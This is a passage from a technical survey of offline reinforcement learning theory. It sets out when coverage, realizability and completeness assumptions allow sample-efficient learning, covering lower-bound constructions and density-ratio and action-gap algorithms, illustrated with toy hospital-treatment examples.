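3. An estimate is too low by at most $\varepsilon_{\mathcal{F},\mathcal{G}}$, so the true squared Bellman error of $\hat f$ is at most $\varepsilon_{\mathcal{F}} + \varepsilon_{\mathcal{F},\mathcal{G}}$.
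4. The change of distribution and the value-error identity turn this into

$$|J_{\hat f}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \le \frac{\sqrt{C_\pi\,(\varepsilon_{\mathcal{F}} + \varepsilon_{\mathcal{F},\mathcal{G}})}}{1-\gamma}.$$

The coefficient $C_\pi$ multiplies the approximation error because a function class can fit well on average over the records but badly at the state-action pairs the policy visits most. As in the version-space bound, more records do not reduce the approximation error.

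The bound for learning a policy is more sensitive. For fitted Q-iteration, Chen and Jiang find a term of

$$\frac{2\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon_{\mathcal{F},\mathcal{F}}}}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $C$ is the largest ratio for any policy at any step, which is 10 for the toy records. If the class misses its updates by a root mean square of 0.1, the term is about 16, in a problem where no value exceeds 5. Bringing it down to 0.5 would take a class that misses by only 0.003. These are worst cases, but they show that a class which looks nearly complete may carry no useful guarantee.

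Jiang and Xie mention a looser, multiplicative condition, which requires the squared distance from $\mathcal{T}^\pi f$ to $\mathcal{G}$ to be at most half the squared Bellman error of $f$. The estimated squared Bellman error is then at least half the true one, so with unlimited data and a realizable class the method can select only functions with zero Bellman error. $\mathcal{G}$ may approximate $\mathcal{T}^\pi f$ poorly when $f$ has a large Bellman error, as long as the approximation becomes accurate as that error shrinks. In the class $\{Q^\pi, f\}$, the ratio of the squared distance to the squared Bellman error is exactly 1 for $f$, so the method cannot distinguish $f$ from $Q^\pi$.

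Approximation error can increase the loss even more under single-policy coverage. Golowich and Moitra study linear classes and measure the inherent Bellman error $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{BE}}$, the largest gap at any state-action pair between the Bellman optimality update of a function in the class and the linear function closest to that update. This error is a distance, while the errors above are squared distances, so the square roots in the earlier bounds amount to linear growth. If the data cover the whole state space, the loss of value iteration also grows linearly with $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{BE}}$. If they cover only the comparator, the loss of Golowich and Moitra's algorithm grows with $\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{BE}}}$, multiplied by a measure of how well the data cover the comparator's average features. An inherent error of 0.01 then contributes in proportion to 0.1.

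Golowich and Moitra also prove that no offline algorithm can do better in general, even with two features and two steps. In a simplified version of their example, the learner can tell from the records how one feature affects the reward, but not how the other does. The comparator chooses between two actions at random, so the unknown effect cancels. A learner that maximises the known part of the reward will choose the action with the higher known reward, even if the difference is no larger than $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{BE}}$, and the unknown effect then no longer cancels. Choosing more randomly protects the learner in this process but loses reward in others that fit the same records. An online learner could try both actions to learn the effect, and its loss grows only linearly in $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{BE}}$. The comparator in this example is not an optimal policy, and they leave open whether the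 offline loss could be linear when it is.

Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) prove in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* that exact completeness can also be insufficient under single-policy coverage when the class contains $Q^\star$ but not the Q-functions of the other policies.

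## Why coverage and realizability together are not enough

### Defeating every algorithm

Fitted-Q evaluation failed in the toy shock problem and in the two-state example, even though the data covered the policy and the class contained its Q-function. Other methods, however, would have succeeded with the same records. Showing that coverage and realizability are not enough requires a problem on which every possible algorithm fails.

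Theorists build such problems from pairs of environments. Suppose two environments have different best first actions, the right action is better than the wrong one by $g$ in each, and both produce records with nearly the same probability distribution. An algorithm that sees only the records chooses in nearly the same way in both environments, so it must often be wrong in at least one. If $D$ is the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event, then the expected loss in at least one environment is at least $\tfrac{g}{2}(1-D)$. When $D$ is zero, no algorithm can guarantee a smaller expected loss than choosing between the two actions at random.

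Chen and Jiang conjectured in 2019 that realizability and bounded concentrability are not enough for sample-efficient learning. They had noticed that every finite-sample guarantee based on the concentrability coefficient also assumed more than realizability, but proving that this was unavoidable seemed beyond the known techniques. Their tree example does not prove the conjecture, because it hides the good action among too many branches for any dataset to cover, and a bounded coefficient rules that out. If the states and actions are finite and the coefficient is bounded, a learner with enough records can always find the best policy. A counterexample would therefore have to make the number of records needed grow with the number of states.

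A counterexample must also have random transitions. If transitions are deterministic, the noise term that biases the naive estimate of the squared Bellman error is zero, and residual minimisation succeeds with coverage and realizability alone.

### Linear features and an early lower bound

The first strong negative results used a weaker kind of coverage. *What Are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (Wang, Foster and Kakade, 2020) assumes that the Q-function of every policy is linear in $d$ known features and that the data vary in every feature direction. As Che states the theorem, any algorithm that comes within 0.5 of the optimal value with probability 0.9 needs on the order of $(d/2)^H$ samples. With 20 features and 20 steps, that is $10^{20}$ samples. Each backward step of the estimation can multiply the error by about $\sqrt{d}$, and this compounds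 over the horizon.

In the discounted setting, Amortila, Jiang and Xie showed in the same year that learning can be impossible with only two states and unlimited data. Suppose a patient in state A receives no reward and moves to state B. A patient in B stays there and receives the same reward every hour, but every recorded hour starts in A. With a discount factor of 0.8, A is worth 0.8 times as much as B. If the single feature is 0.8 in A and 1 in B, the linear class contains the true value function whatever the reward in B. The data also cover the only feature direction, since the feature is 0.8 in every record. But the records never include the reward in B, so no amount of data can determine the value of either state.

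These results left the conjecture open. In the two-state example, the concentrability coefficient is infinite because B never appears as a starting state, so the failure could still be due to the missing data.

### A hidden set of states

Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2022) proved the conjecture in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation*. Their example has two actions and a function class with two members. The class contains the Q-function of every policy, and the concentrability coefficient is at most 16 for all policies. Any algorithm still needs a number of records that grows at least as fast as $S^{1/3}$, where $S$ is the number of states.

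The process works as follows, with the discount set to 0.8:

1. Every patient starts in the same state, and the doctor picks action 1 or action 2. No later choice has any effect.
2. Action 1 leads to state W, which pays 0.3 at every step from then on.
3. Action 2 leads to one of a very large number of intermediate states, drawn uniformly from a hidden subset that Foster and colleagues call planted.
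4. A planted state leads to X with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise to Y. X pays 1 at every step for ever, and Y pays nothing.
5. The other intermediate states are unplanted, and no policy can reach them. An unplanted state leads to Z with probability $\beta$ and otherwise to Y. Z pays $\alpha/\beta$ at every step.

The environment comes in two versions, and in each version any subset of the right size may be the planted one.

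| | Action 2 is worse | Action 2 is better |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states that are planted | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance that a planted state leads to X ($\alpha$) | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance that an unplanted state leads to Z ($\beta$) | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Reward per step in Z | 1/3 | 1 |
| Value of action 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Value of action 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

The learner knows everything except the version and the planted subset. One eighth of the records start in the initial state, half start in a state drawn uniformly from all the intermediate states, and three eighths start in W, X or Y. None start in Z. Each record is a single transition, with no link to the records before and after it.

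In the version where action 2 is worse, $\tfrac12\times\tfrac14 = \tfrac18$ of the records that start in intermediate states lead to X and $\tfrac12\times\tfrac34 = \tfrac38$ lead to Z. The fractions are the same in the other version, where they are $\tfrac14\times\tfrac12 = \tfrac18$ and $\tfrac34\times\tfrac12 = \tfrac38$. The rewards don't distinguish the versions either, since only Z's reward differs between them and no record includes that reward.

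To tell the versions apart, the learner has to see the same intermediate state twice, once at the end of a record of action 2 and once at the start of another record, which shows whether that state leads to X. If there are far more states than records, such matches almost never occur. Foster and colleagues prove that the total variation distance between the two kinds of dataset, averaged over all possible planted subsets, is at most 1/2 whenever the number of records is at most $(S-5)^{1/3}/20$. With the numbers above, every algorithm then has an expected loss of at least 0.1 in some environment, half of what a coin flip would lose. For a million records, the proof needs about $8\times10^{21}$ states. A state described by 14 measurements with 40 possible levels each already has more possible values than that.

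The exponent 1/3 may not be the best possible. An algorithm that searches for matching states needs some multiple of $\sqrt{S}$ records, for the same reason that two people in a fairly small group are likely to share a birthday. The true requirement for this example therefore lies between $S^{1/3}$ and $S^{1/2}$, both of which are unbounded as the state space grows.

### How the example meets each assumption

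Each initial state-action pair has weight 1/16 in the data, and a policy visits any one of them with probability at most 1, so the ratio of visit probability to data weight is at most 16. A planted state is hardest to cover when only a quarter of the intermediate states are planted. If there are $m$ intermediate states, a policy then visits each planted one with probability $4/m$, while each of its state-action pairs has weight $1/(4m)$ in the data, so the ratio is again 16. The ratio is also at most 16 for W, X and Y. The data need not cover Z because no policy reaches it.

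Realizability holds because the reward in Z makes planted and unplanted states equally valuable. A planted state leads to a reward of 1 with probability $\alpha$, and an unplanted one leads to a reward of $\alpha/\beta$ with probability $\beta$, so both average $\alpha$. The Q-function therefore doesn't depend on which states are planted, and it doesn't depend on the policy because only the first action matters. The same function is correct for every policy and every planted subset when action 2 is worse, and another is correct when action 2 is better.

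Completeness is far from satisfied in this example. Let $f$ be the Q-function for the version where action 2 is worse, which gives every intermediate state a value of 1. In the other version, the one-step update of $f$ is 2 at planted states and 2/3 at unplanted ones. A complete class would therefore need a separate function for every possible planted subset. With 1,000 intermediate states, a quarter of them planted, the logarithm of the number of subsets is about 559, and it grows in proportion to the number of states. The basic error bound depends on this logarithm, so the example is consistent with the bound.

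The wrong function $f$ is hard to reject because its update, averaged over the intermediate states in the records, is $\tfrac14\times 2+\tfrac34\times\tfrac23 = 1$, the value that $f$ gives them. No function in a class that treats all intermediate states alike predicts the update better.

This example depends on records that no policy could have produced. If we removed the unplanted states from the data, every remaining record from an intermediate state would reach X with probability $\alpha$, and a few dozen would be enough to solve the problem. Foster and colleagues call the problem over-coverage. Che compares it to training a cleaning robot on data in which someone has placed it on a shelf that it could never reach by itself. A learner that could try action 2 would also need only a few dozen trials, however many states there are. Offline learning can therefore need arbitrarily more data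 than online learning. This is true even for linear functions of two features, since the two Q-functions can serve as the features.

### Records from an actual policy

Hospital records come from real sequences of decisions, so they can't contain unreachable states. Foster and colleagues prove a second theorem for data from a mixture of policies. The class still has two members and contains the Q-function of every policy, and the coefficient is at most $C$, which may be any number from 64 upwards. The number of records required is then at least a constant times

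$$\min\Big\{\frac{S^{1/3}}{(\log S)^2},\; 2^{C/32},\; 2^{1/(1-\gamma)}\Big\}.$$

The construction adds more layers of intermediate states between the first layer and Z. Action 2 picks a layer at random, each half as likely as the one before. Unplanted states in one layer lead to planted states in the next, and only the last layer leads to Z. Every state is reachable, but with $L$ layers the chance of reaching Z is of order $2^{-L}$. The data can therefore give Z an equally small weight without violating coverage, so the revealing reward almost never appears in the data. Without that reward, the learner can't work out the last layer, so it can't work out the layer before it, and so on back to the first decision.

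This theorem is weaker in one respect, because its middle term reaches a million only when $C$ is about 640, and its last term only when the discount factor is at least 0.95. If the class were complete, a coefficient of 640 would only multiply the required number of records by 640.

### Whether complete trajectories help

All of these records are separate transitions. Complete trajectories would make the single-layer example easy, because each patient given action 2 passes through a planted state and ends in X or Y. Foster and colleagues left open whether trajectories help in general.

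Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024) showed in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Role of State Aggregation and Trajectory Data* that coverage and realizability are not enough, even for evaluating a single policy whose Q-function is in the class. Their construction, which Liu, Snyder and Wei reuse, removes the link between early and late steps from the trajectories themselves. Suppose the intermediate states form two groups, and the learner needs to know which group a patient entered. We insert many extra steps, each with two actions. The first keeps the patient in the current group, and the second sends the patient to a random state in either group. The behaviour policy takes each action with equal probability, while the policy of interest always takes the first.

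After a single random move, the rest of the trajectory contains no information about the first group. With 20 inserted steps, only about one trajectory in a million avoids all random moves. Coverage is still good, because at each inserted step the recorded patients are spread evenly over both groups and half of them receive the right action, so the density ratio is at most 4 regardless of the number of steps. Importance sampling would use only the trajectories with no random moves, and here the method also needs enough data to include them.

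Tkachuk and colleagues (2024) found a case where trajectories do help. According to Che, they assume that the Q-function of every policy is linear in $d$ known features and that the data consist of complete trajectories with all-policy coverage. Their algorithm comes within $\varepsilon$ of the optimal value from about

$$\frac{C^4 H^7 d^4}{\varepsilon^2}$$

trajectories, up to logarithms. Because the features of Foster and colleagues' example satisfy the same linear condition, cutting the trajectories into separate transitions is what made that problem hard.

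The algorithm relies on multi-step returns, which add up several recorded rewards before using an estimated value. A one-step target adds only one recorded reward to an estimated value, and it may lie outside the linear class. For each state, the algorithm looks for a number of steps that gives a target within the class. Finding these numbers is computationally inefficient, and the guarantee is far from practical. With 10 features, 20 steps, a coefficient of 2 and an allowed loss of 10% of the maximum return, the formula gives about 50 trillion trajectories before constants. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Finite-Horizon Offline RL* (2025) extends the positive result to policy evaluation.

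The result of Jia and colleagues doesn't contradict this, because it only requires the class to contain the Q-function of the policy being evaluated. The inserted random moves create many other policies, whose Q-functions can depend on the hidden groups.

### Completeness with coverage of one policy

Completeness removes the difficulty when the data cover every policy, as Chen and Jiang's guarantee for fitted Q-iteration shows. With single-policy coverage, the version-space method also needed the function class to contain the Q-function of every candidate policy. Liu, Snyder and Wei settled an open question in 2026 by proving that, under this weaker coverage, it is not enough for the class to contain $Q^\star$ and be complete under the Bellman optimality operator.

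In their example, the first action is $u$ or $v$. One of them pays 1 with probability 1/2 and leads to a random state in group A. The other pays 1 with probability $1/2+\Delta$ and leads to a random state in group B. Each group contains $m$ states, and the learner doesn't know which states belong to which group. States in group A all lead to a state $s_A$, and those in group B lead to $s_B$. There the patient receives a last treatment $x$, $y$ or $z$:

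| Last treatment | Reward in $s_A$ | Reward in $s_B$ |
|---|---|---|
| $z$ | 0 | 1 |
| the better of $x$ and $y$ | 1 | 0 |
| the worse of $x$ and $y$ | −2 | −2 |

The doctors chose $u$ and $v$ equally often and always gave $z$ at the end. The optimal policy starts with whichever of $u$ and $v$ leads to group B and then gives $z$, for a total of $3/2+\Delta$. The records cover this policy with a coefficient of 2, but they contain nothing about $x$ and $y$, so the learner can't know which of those is harmful. In $s_A$, guessing between them would earn −1/2 on average and $z$ earns 0, so $z$ is the only sensible last treatment. The learner must find out whether $u$ or $v$ leads to group B, because choosing the wrong one lowers the total by $1+\Delta$.

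The learner can find out in two ways. It can compare the rewards of $u$ and $v$, which takes on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ records if they differ by $\Delta$. Or it can look for an intermediate state that appears both after the first action and at the start of another record, which takes on the order of $\sqrt{m}$ records. For $n$ records of each of the three steps, Liu, Snyder and Wei bound the total variation distance by $6n^2/m + 4\sqrt{n}\,\Delta$ if $m \ge 4n^2$. With 10,000 records of each step, $\Delta = 0.0005$ and $m = 10^{10}$ states per group, every algorithm earns on average at least 0.37 less than the best policy, which earns 1.5.

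The four functions in the class satisfy completeness because the update takes a maximum over treatments. A patient in $s_A$ or $s_B$ can earn 1 with the right treatment, so the update is 1 for every intermediate state. At the first step, the two candidate functions for $u$ and $v$ differ by only $\Delta$. The learner can know $Q^\star$ almost exactly for the first two steps and still not know what to do, because achieving the value of 1 in $s_A$ requires a treatment that never appears in the records. The version-space method would need the Q-function of the policy that always gives $z$. That function is 0 for states in group A and 1 for states in group B, so a realizable class would need one function for every possible division into groups.

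A learner given trajectories could see immediately which action leads to $s_B$. Jia and colleagues preserve the lower bound by inserting random moves. The learner then needs at least on the order of $\min\{2^H,\sqrt{S},1/\Delta^2\}/\mathrm{poly}(H)$ trajectories, even though the coefficient is at most 4.

Some failures under these assumptions come from the algorithm. Suppose the data are consistent with two candidates for $Q^\star$ in a problem with one state and two actions, $x$ and $y$. The first candidate gives $x$ a value of 1 and $y$ a value of 0, and the second gives them values of 0.49 and 0.51. A common form of pessimism selects the candidate with the lowest optimal value, which is the second, and takes its best action, $y$. If the first candidate is true, this loses 1 relative to choosing $x$. Choosing $x$ loses at most 0.02 under either candidate. Liu, Snyder and Wei design an algorithm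 that compares policies by their loss in this way.

They also identify conditions under which completeness and single-policy coverage suffice. One is a fixed margin between the best action and the next best in every state. Another is an objective that penalises departures from a reference policy. In the example with two groups, a strict penalty for leaving the doctors' practice would rule out $x$ and $y$. The optimal values of the two groups would then be 0 and 1, and a realizable class would have to distinguish them. Conservative Q-learning, a widely used method that lowers the estimated values of actions outside the data, uses this penalised setting. Earlier guarantees for the method covered only problems small enough to tabulate.

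### Why linear classes escape

Golowich and Moitra's 2024 result is positive under completeness for the maximum and single-policy coverage, which look like the same assumptions. Their function class is linear, and their algorithm runs in polynomial time. Che adds the condition that rewards are deterministic and linear in the features.

Completeness is a much stronger requirement for a linear class, as the two-group example shows. The class in that example contains one function for the case where $x$ is better than $y$ and another for the opposite case. A linear class that contains both also contains their average. Under the average, $x$ and $y$ are each worth −1/2 in $s_A$, so the best treatment there is $z$, worth 0. In $s_B$ the best treatment is still $z$, worth 1. The update of the average is therefore 0 for states in group A and 1 for states in group B. To be complete, the linear class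 would need features that separate the groups, and the learner, who knows the features, could then use them to find the answer.

### Which combinations allow learning

The table summarizes the results so far. "Yes" means that some algorithm needs a number of records polynomial in the coverage coefficient, the horizon, the accuracy and the complexity of the class, and independent of the number of states. "No" means that every algorithm fails on some problem that meets the assumptions. The table omits density-ratio assumptions and forms of coverage stronger than a bounded concentrability coefficient.

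| The class contains or satisfies | Coverage | Records | Learnable? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness for the maximum | none | transitions | No | Chen and Jiang |
| $Q^\pi$ for every policy, linear | feature coverage | transitions | No | Wang, Foster and Kakade, cited by Che |
| $Q^\pi$ for every policy | all-policy | transitions | No | Foster and colleagues |
| $Q^\pi$ for every policy, linear | all-policy | trajectories | Yes | Tkachuk and colleagues, cited by Che |
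| $Q^\pi$ for one policy | single-policy | trajectories | No | Jia and colleagues, cited by Che |
| Completeness for the maximum | all-policy | transitions | Yes | Chen and Jiang |
| $Q^\pi$ for every candidate, and completeness for the comparator | single-policy | transitions | Yes | Jiang and Xie |
| Linear MDP | single-policy | trajectories | Yes | Jin and colleagues |
| Completeness for the maximum, linear, with deterministic linear rewards | single-policy | transitions | Yes | Golowich and Moitra, cited by Che |
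| Completeness for the maximum, general class | single-policy | either | No | Liu, Snyder and Wei |
| The same, with a fixed margin between actions | single-policy | transitions | Yes | Liu, Snyder and Wei |
| $Q^\pi$ for every policy, linear | single-policy | trajectories | Open in 2025 | Che |

In 2025, Che knew of no result for the last row and suspected that the multi-step returns of Tkachuk and colleagues would be enough. The 2026 lower bound for trajectories doesn't settle the question, because the function class in that example lacks the Q-functions of most policies.

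## Learning from realizability with density ratios or stronger coverage

Algorithms use completeness to estimate squared Bellman errors. But the value-error identity involves only the average Bellman error under the policy's occupancy. This average is much easier to estimate from records than the squared errors, provided we can average under that occupancy.

### Weighting the Bellman error

Let $w^\pi = d^\pi/d^D$ be the density ratio of the policy $\pi$, also called its weight function. Multiplying and dividing by the data distribution turns the identity into an average over the records:

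$$J_f(\pi) - J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{d^D}\Big[w^\pi(s,a)\big(f(s,a) - r - \gamma f(s',\pi)\big)\Big].$$

One next state per recorded hour is now enough, because the randomness of $s'$ is not squared, so it averages out and leaves no noise term.

The records don't reveal $w^\pi$, but we can choose a class $\mathcal{W}$ of candidate weight functions and look for the $f$ that does best against the worst of them:

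$$\hat f = \arg\min_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\;\max_{w\in\mathcal{W}}\;\Big|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{(s,a,r,s')} w(s,a)\big(f(s,a) - r - \gamma f(s',\pi)\big)\Big|.$$

Chen and Jiang (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Value and Density-Ratio Realizability*, credit the guarantee for this method, marginalised importance sampling, to the 2018 work on the curse of horizon and to a later paper by Uehara, Huang and Jiang. It assumes that $\mathcal{F}$ contains $Q^\pi$, that $\mathcal{W}$ contains $w^\pi$, and that no weight exceeds $C$. The proof is short:

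1. With high probability, every average in the formula is within some $\varepsilon_n$ of its expectation, where $\varepsilon_n$ is of order $C V_{\max}\sqrt{\log(|\mathcal{F}||\mathcal{W}|/\delta)/n}$.
2. The Bellman error of $Q^\pi$ is zero everywhere, so its expected average is zero whatever the weights. Its worst average is therefore at most $\varepsilon_n$, and so is that of $\hat f$.
3. Since $w^\pi$ is one of the weights, the Bellman error of $\hat f$ under $d^\pi$ averages at most $2\varepsilon_n$. The identity then gives $|J_{\hat f}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \le 2\varepsilon_n/(1-\gamma)$.

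In the toy shock problem, the weights for always adding the drug are 2.5 on (unstable, add), 0 on (unstable, wait) and 1.25 on (stable, wait). The function $h$, which the naive squared loss preferred to $Q^\pi$, has a weighted average of $0.1 \times 2.5 \times 0.4 = 0.1$. The average for $Q^\pi$ is 0, so the method now correctly chooses $Q^\pi$.

The guarantee fails without the right weights. If we raise the value that the poor guess $f$ from the first table gives to (unstable, wait) from 3.0 to 3.5, its Bellman errors become 1.2, 0 and −0.2, and their unweighted average over the records is $0.12 - 0.12 = 0$. If $\mathcal{W}$ contains only the constant 1, the method can't distinguish $f$ from $Q^\pi$, although $f$ overvalues the policy by 0.75. Coverage therefore brings a second realizability assumption, because the records must cover the policy and the class $\mathcal{W}$ we supply must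 also contain the density ratio that describes this coverage.

The class $\mathcal{W}$ does not have to contain $w^\pi$ itself. Since the average is linear in $w$, it is enough for $w^\pi$ to be a weighted mean of functions in $\mathcal{W}$. Chen and Jiang point out that it is also enough for some $w$ in the class to give the same average Bellman error as $w^\pi$ for every $f$ in $\mathcal{F}$. In the example with two brands of monitor, the ratio was infinite because no patient on brand B received the drug. If the functions in $\mathcal{F}$ ignore the brand, a weight of 2.5 on the treated patients of brand A still gives the right average.

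This method is consistent with the lower bound of Foster and colleagues. In their example, the density ratio is zero on the unplanted states and positive on the planted ones, so a class guaranteed to contain it needs a function for every possible planted subset. The logarithm of the class's size therefore grows with the number of states.

### The optimal value without an optimal policy

Applying the method to every candidate policy would require the Q-function, or the density ratio, of every candidate. Chen and Jiang study the case where the only realizability assumptions are $Q^\star \in \mathcal{F}$ and $w^\star \in \mathcal{W}$, where $w^\star$ is the density ratio of the optimal policy. They work with a finite horizon and use the Bellman update with a maximum over actions. Their algorithm discards every $f$ whose average Bellman error is large under some weight function at some step,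 then picks the remaining $f$ with the lowest starting value.

That starting value is close to the optimal value $J(\pi^\star)$. It can't be much too high, because $Q^\star$ survives the test and the algorithm takes the lowest value. Nor can it be much too low. Any surviving $f$ values its own favourite action at least as highly as the optimal action, and its Bellman error is small on average along the optimal policy's path. Following that path step by step, its starting value must be at least the rewards that the optimal policy collects, minus a small error for each step. To come within $\varepsilon$, the algorithm needs

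$$\frac{8\,C^2H^5\log(2|\mathcal{F}||\mathcal{W}|H/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

transitions. For 20 steps, weights up to 2, a thousand functions in each class, $\delta = 0.05$ and an error of 2 out of a possible 20, this is about 500 million.

Yet the chosen function's greedy policy can earn nothing. In Chen and Jiang's example, the action "left" leads to a reward of 1, "right" leads to a reward of 0, and the records contain only the left branch. Suppose $f$ agrees with $Q^\star$ except that it also gives a value of 1 to "right" and to the state behind it. Then $f$ fits every record and gives the correct starting value of 1. But it values both actions equally, so its greedy policy may go right and earn 0.

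### Regularising towards the records

Zhan, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability*, deal with such ties by changing the objective. They search over occupancies instead of policies. A non-negative function $d$ of state and action is the occupancy of some policy exactly when it satisfies the flow equations

$$\sum_a d(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,d_0(s) + \gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,d(s',a') \quad\text{for every state } s.$$

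Finding the best policy then means maximising the average reward under $d$ subject to these equations. Zhan and colleagues subtract a penalty for departing from the data distribution, for example $\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\mathbb{E}_{d^D}[w^2]$ with $w = d/d^D$. A multiplier $v(s)$ for each state enforces the flow equations, which gives

$$L_\alpha(v,w) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{d_0}[v(s)] + \mathbb{E}_{d^D}\big[w(s,a)\,(r + \gamma v(s') - v(s))\big] - \tfrac{\alpha}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{d^D}\big[w(s,a)^2\big].$$

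The algorithm, PRO-RL, replaces the expectations with averages over the records. It finds the $w$ in a class $\mathcal{W}$ that maximises the result for the worst $v$ in a class $\mathcal{V}$. Given the solution $\hat w$, its policy chooses each action with probability proportional to $\hat w(s,a)\,\pi_D(a\mid s)$. If the behaviour policy is unknown, the algorithm can imitate the reweighted records instead, which takes little extra data.

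Let $(v^\star_\alpha, w^\star_\alpha)$ be the solution when $v$ and $w$ are unrestricted. Apart from bounds on the size of the functions, the assumptions are:

- the density ratio $w^\star_\alpha$ of the regularised optimal policy is at most $B$ everywhere;
- $w^\star_\alpha \in \mathcal{W}$;
- $v^\star_\alpha \in \mathcal{V}$.

Each of these has to hold only for a single policy or a single function, not for all candidate policies or every function in a class.

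Completeness is unnecessary because the solution is a saddle point, meaning that neither $v^\star_\alpha$ nor $w^\star_\alpha$ can be improved while the other stays fixed. The pair remains a saddle point when both searches are restricted to smaller classes that contain it. The penalty makes the objective curve downwards in $w$, so any $w$ that scores almost as well as $w^\star_\alpha$ must be close to it. The sampling error in the objective shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$ and bounds the squared distance between $\hat w$ and $w^\star_\alpha$, so the distance shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$. The loss against the regularised optimum is at most $2/(1-\gamma)$ times this distance. The number of records needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of that optimum therefore grows like $1/\varepsilon^4$.

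A hospital wants the true optimum, not the regularised one. In the toy problem with $\alpha = 1$, the regularised optimum adds the drug in 39% of unstable hours, up from 25% in the records, and earns 0.64 per hour on average. The true optimum always adds it and earns 0.75. As $\alpha$ falls, the regularised optimum adds the drug more often, and below about $\alpha = 0.27$ the two optima are the same. Zhan and colleagues prove that every finite problem has such a threshold, though it depends on the unknown dynamics.

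To guarantee a loss of at most $\varepsilon$ against the true optimum without knowing the threshold, they set $\alpha$ proportional to $\varepsilon$. The number of records then grows like

$$\frac{B^6}{\varepsilon^6(1-\gamma)^6},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is measured in average reward per step. With $B = 2.5$, $\gamma = 0.8$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this is about four trillion, before constants and logarithms, for a problem with three state-action pairs. The formula is polynomial, which was the open question, but it doesn't tell anyone how many patients to enrol.

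This version needs the records to cover both the true optimum and the regularised one. Capping the weights at a chosen $B$ removes the second requirement if the records come from an actual behaviour policy. When the records cover no optimal policy, the cap still gives a guarantee relative to the best policy whose density ratio is at most $B$. However, the functions that the classes must contain depend on $B$ and $\alpha$. Chen and Jiang object that $v^\star_\alpha$ satisfies no Bellman equation and can hardly be called a value function, so it is difficult to judge whether a given class contains it. If the classes contain the required functions only up to a small error $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{app}}$, the loss against the true optimum can stay at the order of $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{app}}^{1/3}$ no matter how many records there are.

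Without the penalty, the rate improves to $1/\varepsilon^2$ and the targets become the ordinary $V^\star$ and $w^\star$, but the coverage condition is strict. The data must cover the states that any policy visits, and the optimal policy must visit every state as often as the data does, up to a constant factor. An archive with many patients in states that good care avoids would fail the second requirement.

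### A gap between the best and second-best actions

Chen and Jiang keep the ordinary $Q^\star$ and rule out ties instead. The gap of a Q-function is the smallest difference, over all states and steps, between the values of its best and second-best actions. In the toy problem, the gap of $Q^\star$ is $3.75 - 3.25 = 0.5$. They assume that the gap of $Q^\star$ is positive and known, and they discard every function in $\mathcal{F}$ with a smaller gap before running the algorithm described above.

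The argument about the starting value then gives more. Each time the chosen $\hat f$ prefers a different action from the optimal one, its starting value rises by at least the gap. But that value can't exceed $J(\pi^\star)$ by more than the sampling error, so the disagreements must be rare:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^\star}\big[\text{number of steps at which } \pi_{\hat f} \ne \pi^\star\big] \;\le\; \frac{H \times (\text{error per step})}{\text{gap}}.$$

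The expectation follows the optimal policy's path, which the data cover. A policy that rarely departs from the optimal one along that path loses at most $H$ for each expected departure. No coverage of the learned policy is needed, because a patient for whom the two policies never disagree stays on the covered path. The number of transitions required is

$$\frac{8\,C^2H^7\log(2|\mathcal{F}||\mathcal{W}|H/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2\,\text{gap}^2},$$

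about 840 billion with the earlier numbers and a gap of 0.5. Learning the policy takes 1,600 times as many transitions as estimating its value. The rate in $\varepsilon$ is far better than that of Zhan and colleagues, but the records must cover the optimal policy, at least as far as $\mathcal{F}$ can tell.

Gaps may often be missing, since two antibiotics may be equally good for many patients and neighbouring doses of one drug nearly always are. Chen and Jiang show that a few tied states do no harm if no weight function puts much weight on them. If the gap is unknown, they propose guessing it, halving the guess repeatedly, and trying out each resulting policy until one achieves close to the estimated optimal value. This needs new interaction with patients, though the number of trials doesn't depend on the size of the function classes.

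### Covering the other good policies

Even if we knew $Q^\star$ exactly in every state that one optimal policy visits, a policy that picks a best action in each of those states might still fail. When actions tie, it may choose one that leads to a state outside that set. Mao (2023), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Additional Covering Distributions*, asks how much more the data needs to cover.

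It is enough to cover every optimal policy, including those whose rule changes over time. Suppose $\hat\pi$ picks a best action in every covered state. The starting states are covered, so following $\hat\pi$ for one step and an optimal policy afterwards is optimal. The states this combination reaches at the second step are therefore covered, and $\hat\pi$ picks a best action there too. The same argument applies at each later step until the end of the stay. With a finite sample, the covering distribution must also cover nearly optimal policies, within a margin that shrinks as the data grow.

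In Mao's algorithm, the user supplies such a distribution separately from the records. The algorithm uses weight functions to estimate $Q^\star$ accurately under that distribution, then picks the action with the highest estimated value. The records must cover what happens when patients start from this distribution and receive optimal care. The loss shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$, without requiring a gap or a penalty.

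The covering distribution lets us use outside knowledge. If we know nothing about good care, we can use the data distribution, but then the archive must cover optimal treatment from every state in it, including states that result from bad decisions. Adding badly treated patients could therefore break the assumption. If an expert can identify the states that good treatment leads to, the archive only has to cover optimal treatment from those states. Mao concedes that such a distribution may be hard to obtain, and that covering all nearly optimal policies is a stronger requirement than covering one.

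### Separating estimation from decision

With ties, the data can determine the optimal value and still leave the right action unclear. Liu, Snyder and Wei build their positive results on this distinction. Let $\mathcal{F}_{\mathrm{conf}}$ be the set of Q-functions that the records have not ruled out. Their algorithm's loss satisfies

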